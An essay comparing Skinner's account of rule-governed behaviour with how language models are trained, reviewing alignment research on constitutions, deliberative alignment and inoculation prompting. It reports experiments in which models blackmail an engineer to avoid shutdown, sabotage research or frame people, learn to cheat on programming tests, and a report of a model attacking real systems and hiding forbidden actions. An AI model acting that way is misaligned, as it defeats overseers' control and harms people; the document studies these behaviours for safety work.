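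OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for training reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers put the relevant safety policy in the system prompt, collect reasoning that refers to it, and delete the policy from the resulting examples. They train the model on these examples so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it, then reward its answers using a judge that can see the policy. OpenAI contrasts this with RLHF and Constitutional AI, which use such texts to produce training data but do not show them to the model being trained.

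In OpenAI's example, a user sends a coded message asking how to pay for a pornographic website without the police tracing him. The model decodes it, writes that it should check the policy, notes that the policy covers requests for help in breaking the law, and refuses. A model trained this way could also recall the policy on illegal acts before answering the wifi request. Such a model is the closest match to the apprentice, who in Skinner's words "acts as he instructs himself to act by reciting a poem". *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that OpenAI has since used the method to teach models a written specification against scheming.

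The match is still imperfect, because the verse controls the apprentice's strokes, while a model might settle on an answer for other reasons and recite the policy without being guided by it. The method also relies on consequences, since the judge rewards answers that comply. If the recited policy does control the answer, this reward for compliance makes the model's training history look more like pliance than tracking.

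The table shows what happens to the wifi request under each method.

| Method | Where the rule is | What the consequence acts on |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | In the raters' guidelines, if they have any | The model's answer |
| Constitutional AI, rewriting stage | With the model that rewrites the answer | Nothing; the new model copies the rewritten answer |
| Constitutional AI, reward stage | With the judge | The model's answer |
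| Rule-based rewards | With the grader, as separate statements | The model's answer |
| Deliberative alignment | In the model's reasoning, recalled from training | The reasoning and the answer it leads to |
| System prompt | In front of the model as it answers | Nothing at the time; earlier training rewarded following instructions |

A developer could test these differences by reversing a rule without further training. A model that follows the rule in its system prompt should change its behaviour in the next conversation. A model trained by deliberative alignment should go on reciting the old policy, because it has memorised it. The Constitutional AI model should also keep its old behaviour, but without needing to recite the old text.

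### Skinner on machines

Skinner might have rejected the comparison. He wrote in 1969 that "computers merely follow rules", though he added that people sometimes do too. He likened computers to an unmotivated machine that works a bellows, because the state of the fire matters only to the machine's designer and builder.

Skinner knew of machines that learned, and in the same chapter he mentions some, designed by mathematicians, whose probabilities of responding changed with consequences. He complained that these devices revealed little about behaviour, which he thought psychologists could study more directly. Palmer is more favourable to the idea in his foreword to the book, where he writes that a program that simulated the variation and selection of behaviour could in principle generate any behaviour within its limits. ABAI's post similarly argues that computer systems can do only what they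 are told unless consequences can change them.

Skinner's remark still describes the training program, which applies the same arithmetic to every score, but it describes the resulting model poorly. No programmer wrote the model's reply to the wifi request, and its past answers and their scores help explain why it refuses. Skinner held that to speak of an act's purpose is to refer to its characteristic consequences, and by that standard a reward-trained answer has a purpose.

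His point about motivation is harder to dismiss. The consequences of an answer change the model during training, but after release they usually affect the user, the neighbour and the company, while the model stays unchanged, like the machine at the bellows.

### From orders to reasons

The early principles of Constitutional AI were short instructions to a judge. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written for its model Claude, generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it keeps. Anthropic hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to construct the rules itself, and to find the best action where they fail. It compares this to trusting experienced professionals instead of handing them a checklist. Nolan (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, describes the change as a move from listing principles to teaching the model why it should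 act in certain ways.

The new constitution differs from the earlier one more in how much it explains than in how precise it is. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in an extract in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, reads the new document as a set of broad standards, but sees the same tendency in Anthropic's earlier constitution. The 2022 instruction to choose what a wise and friendly person would say was broad, but it gave no reasons.

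OpenAI has moved in a similar direction with its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organises the guidance around five values so that models can use judgement when their instructions don't cover a case. The revision explains existing principles more clearly and drops much of the detailed style advice, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It keeps firm boundaries and an order of authority among instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds it close in philosophy to the old version and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*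 (2026).

Skinner expected rules to develop somewhat like this. In his first note on the chapter, he suggested that commands turn into descriptions, as when "Give me a drink!" becomes "I am thirsty." A craftsman at first gives his apprentice orders, and later gets the same result by describing the consequences of doing the job in different ways. Skinner thought laws also begin as orders and come to describe behaviour and its usual consequences.

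The resemblance is only partial, because Skinner's descriptions concern consequences for the listener. The apprentice who hears what slow strokes do to the fire can benefit from using them. A constitution that explains why privacy matters describes effects on the neighbour, but the consequence that changes the model is a score. The explanation may work more like augmenting, by making an outcome matter more. It may also have no effect on the model, depending on whether developers give the text to the model or only to a judge.

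Still, a reason can support an exception that a bare order does not allow. Suppose the user adds that the neighbour has forgotten her password and asked him to get her back online. A model that follows the order "never help anyone get into a neighbour's wifi" should refuse. If the reason about privacy controls the model's answer instead, the model should help, provided it has grounds to believe him.

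## What experiments on language models show

Experiments can test whether a reason changes what a model does in cases like the forgotten password. Skinner's distinction and the research on people suggest three predictions. A stated rule should make a model slow to adjust when consequences change. Principles and reasons should carry over to new situations better than rewards or examples for particular cases. Describing a behaviour in words during training should change what the training teaches. Behaviour analysts have directly tested only the first prediction. The rest of the evidence comes from AI researchers looking for ways to make models safer, so how it bears on Skinner's distinction is a matter of interpretation.

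### Keeping to a rule when the odds change

Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, four of the leading models of early 2026. Each model played rock–paper–scissors and chose before every round whether to face Sam or Alex. For 40 rounds one of them, say Sam, was the better choice, with a 70% chance of a win, 15% of a tie and 15% of a loss. The odds were then reversed for another 40 rounds, so that Alex became the better choice. Only some runs included a rule in the prompt, such as "Sam is not very good at this game". The researchers ran each version with and without extended reasoning.

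All four models showed rule-based insensitivity. It was greatest in GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which hardly adapted, and smaller in Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. Extended reasoning affected the models differently and did little to reduce the insensitivity.

The abstract lists Claude Opus 4.5 among the insensitive models, but Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt add in their key findings for the journal that it "remained flexible". Both descriptions can be true if insensitivity means a difference between runs with and without the rule. The rule could have made Claude slower to switch to Alex without stopping it from switching. Claude would then be the mildest case, or close to it, rather than an exception.

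Staying with Sam may also be reasonable. The rule describes a lasting trait, and the first 40 rounds confirm it, so a player could blame later losses on bad luck. But a rough calculation shows that bad luck soon becomes an unlikely explanation. If a player wins 15% of rounds and loses 70% against the stronger opponent, and the reverse against the weaker one, each loss to Sam is about 4.7 times (0.70/0.15) as likely if Sam is strong as if he is weak. Each win counts equally in the other direction. Seven losses, two wins and a tie are therefore about 2,200 times as likely against a strong Sam, so a player who thinks Sam may have changed should switch within ten rounds.

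A player who is certain that skill never changes must weigh all the rounds together. The 40 rounds in which Sam looked weak then offset the 40 in which he looks strong, so the player has no good reason to switch before the end. The wording of the rule encourages the assumption that skill is fixed, and on that assumption even extreme persistence can be rational. An experimenter could test this explanation by changing the rule to "Sam is playing badly today", which supports the same first choice but implies nothing about later rounds. If the models persisted just as long, it would be much harder to argue that they were treating the rule as evidence.

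Lack of contact with the new consequences explains some of the human cases, but it is a weaker explanation here because a model that stays with Sam loses most of its rounds. The model does not, however, find out how well it would now do against Alex.

The main limit of the experiment is that it involved no training. The models' parameters stayed the same, and the models received both the rule and the wins and losses as text in the conversation. The experiment therefore compares a rule in the prompt with feedback, and it cannot show whether a model trained by reward or one trained on a constitution would adapt faster.

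The researchers expected this result because of Skinner's distinction, but so far the distinction mostly redescribes the result rather than explaining it. Skinner's account suggests that the rule works because earlier training rewarded following instructions. Testing the same model before that training would check this explanation. If it is right, the model should give less weight to the sentence about Sam.

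### Reasons and unfamiliar situations

Researchers working on Constitutional AI asked early on whether a broad rule works better than narrow ones in unfamiliar situations. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) gave one judge model principles against five specific traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. They gave another judge only general guidance, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They then trained a reward model on each judge's choices.

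The reward model based on the general guidance was only slightly worse at marking down the five traits. It was also better at detecting ordinary harmful answers than a reward model trained on human ratings. When people compared answers, they found those of an assistant trained with it almost as harmless as those of an assistant trained on more specific principles. This worked only with the largest models, and detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

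A capable judge can evidently do a lot with a one-sentence principle, although the assistant itself still received only scores. Kundu and colleagues also point out that such a short principle leaves important questions of value to a model whose workings are opaque.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put the reasons into the examples the model itself learned from. They tested Anthropic's models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI learns from company emails that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the others, the AI could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

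The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 artificial dilemmas of the same kind, in all of which the AI behaved well. They then tried examples that also explained the good behaviour. To get these, they gave the model that wrote the answers an instruction, such as to think carefully about its role and work openly within society's rules, and deleted the instruction before training. In a third approach, the examples were conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice.

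| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

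The drop from 15% to 3% is the most informative comparison, because the AI acted well in both sets of examples. The advice data shows more striking generalisation. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to do more without human approval. That conversation is very different from one in which an AI reads emails about its own shutdown, yet training on the advice data worked as well as training on a data set 28 times as large. It also gave the best overall result on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of unethical choices was 19%.

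Training on near copies of the test had a narrower effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents discussing Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. Training on a large collection of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The reduction lasted through later reward training aimed at harmlessness.

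These results support half of the prediction. Reasons carried over better than examples of correct behaviour alone, but most of the experiments trained models to imitate text, so they provide little evidence on how reasons compare with reward. The researchers report similar effects from using the same dilemmas in reward training, but do not compare the two. The answers with reasons may also have been better in other ways, and the researchers say they do not fully understand why their methods work.

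Their own explanation relies little on rules. They think Claude read the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on the way AIs behave in fiction. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 did behave worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Stories about well-behaved AIs would change what the model expects of such a character. A story is more like Skinner's example to be copied than like a maxim, so calling the result rule-governed uses the term loosely and explains little. A better test would be to let the model write out its reasons, replace them with reasons for the opposite choice, and see whether its action changes.

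A later report is less encouraging about how far such training generalizes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned that Claude had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is consistent with the earlier results, which showed that some training generalizes further than other training, but not that it generalizes far enough.

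Research on teaching principles through documents has also had mixed results. Among the studies that *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews, one found that the benefits can survive later reward training. Another found that the benefits tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length, and that the documents brought no clear improvement in more realistic tests.

### Naming a habit while training it

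AI developers sometimes use an instruction to alter the effect of training, much as the false tips altered people's choices. In October 2025 two groups described inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on examples of an unwanted behaviour, with an added instruction asking for that behaviour, and leave the instruction out after training. The model then shows less of the behaviour than if it had been trained without the instruction.

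Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained this way normally keeps both habits in other conversations. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed the sentence after training, the model answered in English, though often still in capitals.

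The method also works on more serious problems. A model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples almost eliminated the harmful answers, although the model still learned to write insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found the effect in four other settings, in a separate paper whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*. In one setting, every training example was code that cheated on a programming problem by passing only the visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after this training than before. Instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57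 and 0.90. But the method is sensitive to wording. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made that instruction much less effective.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose, for example, that a model choosing between Spanish and English would use Spanish 2% of the time without the instruction. Training on one Spanish example then pushes it towards Spanish in proportion to 1 − 0.02, or 0.98. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, that figure falls to 0.05, so the push is about a twentieth as strong. The standard model of human learning by reward has the same property, since its correction, *r* − *V*, shrinks as the result becomes more expected.

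By the same logic, training a model on good behaviour should have more effect when the instruction makes that behaviour surprising. Kutasov and colleagues told a model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, then trained it on answers in which it behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour more than training in which the instruction did not conflict with the good behaviour.

Both 2025 papers trained models to imitate examples, so neither tested how a description changes the effect of a reward. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, cite a result from Anthropic's reward training, in which inoculation reduced misalignment by 75 to 90%. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They rewarded it for passing tests on 103 programming problems, but made the tests wrong, so the model could pass only by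 cheating. The models that learned to cheat also became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague. When they stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case, the models still cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. The effect may not be universal, since Golechha and colleagues found no benefit in the models they tried.

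Jose and Stastny then taught the model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then endorsed this view, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. When reward training later taught it to cheat without the special prompt, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

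A description can therefore change what a reward teaches when it is in the prompt, but may not when the model has only learned to agree with it. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They found that when documents linked cheating to particular ethical views, the resulting cheating models did hold those views. Catania's students showed a similar gap. They wrote the guesses they had been told to write, but their pressing only sometimes matched them.

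Skinner's idea of a discriminative stimulus accounts for much of this. Just as the rat presses less when its light is off, a model that learned a habit with an instruction present shows less of it when the instruction is gone. The habit should also return when something similar appears, and Dubiński and colleagues did bring inoculated behaviour back with prompts that resembled the original instruction, and even with some that stated the opposite. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that revived a behaviour most strongly put the model in an internal state close to the one the training instruction produced. That similarity predicted the revival better than the wording did.

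*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness when the instruction includes an invented word. Merely mentioning a quarantine in the prompt raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on one set of tests, and negating the original instruction often failed to prevent the behaviour. A refinement in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reduced such leakage in all 36 comparisons with the standard method, though three of the differences were too uncertain to count.

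The instruction's meaning seems to matter. If the instruction worked only as a signal, like a light, any sentence that was present in training and absent later should work. But Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one not to write code in a certain programming language, worked much less well. In the experiment on insecure code, Tan and colleagues found that a sentence worded much like an effective one, but with no mention of the flaws, did not prevent the harmful answers.

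Tan and colleagues also showed that training can supply the necessary meaning. They first trained a model to answer in Spanish after the words "You are Bob", and those words then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A parallel attempt with "You are Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect. The earlier training provided the kind of history that, on Skinner's account, gives words their control. That history explains why the words worked, because changing it changed their effect.

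However, the explanation relies on Skinner's general account of stimuli and hardly at all on his distinction between contingency-shaped and rule-governed behaviour. When a model has learned to cheat through reward and cheats mainly after certain words, consequences have shaped its cheating and a verbal stimulus controls it.
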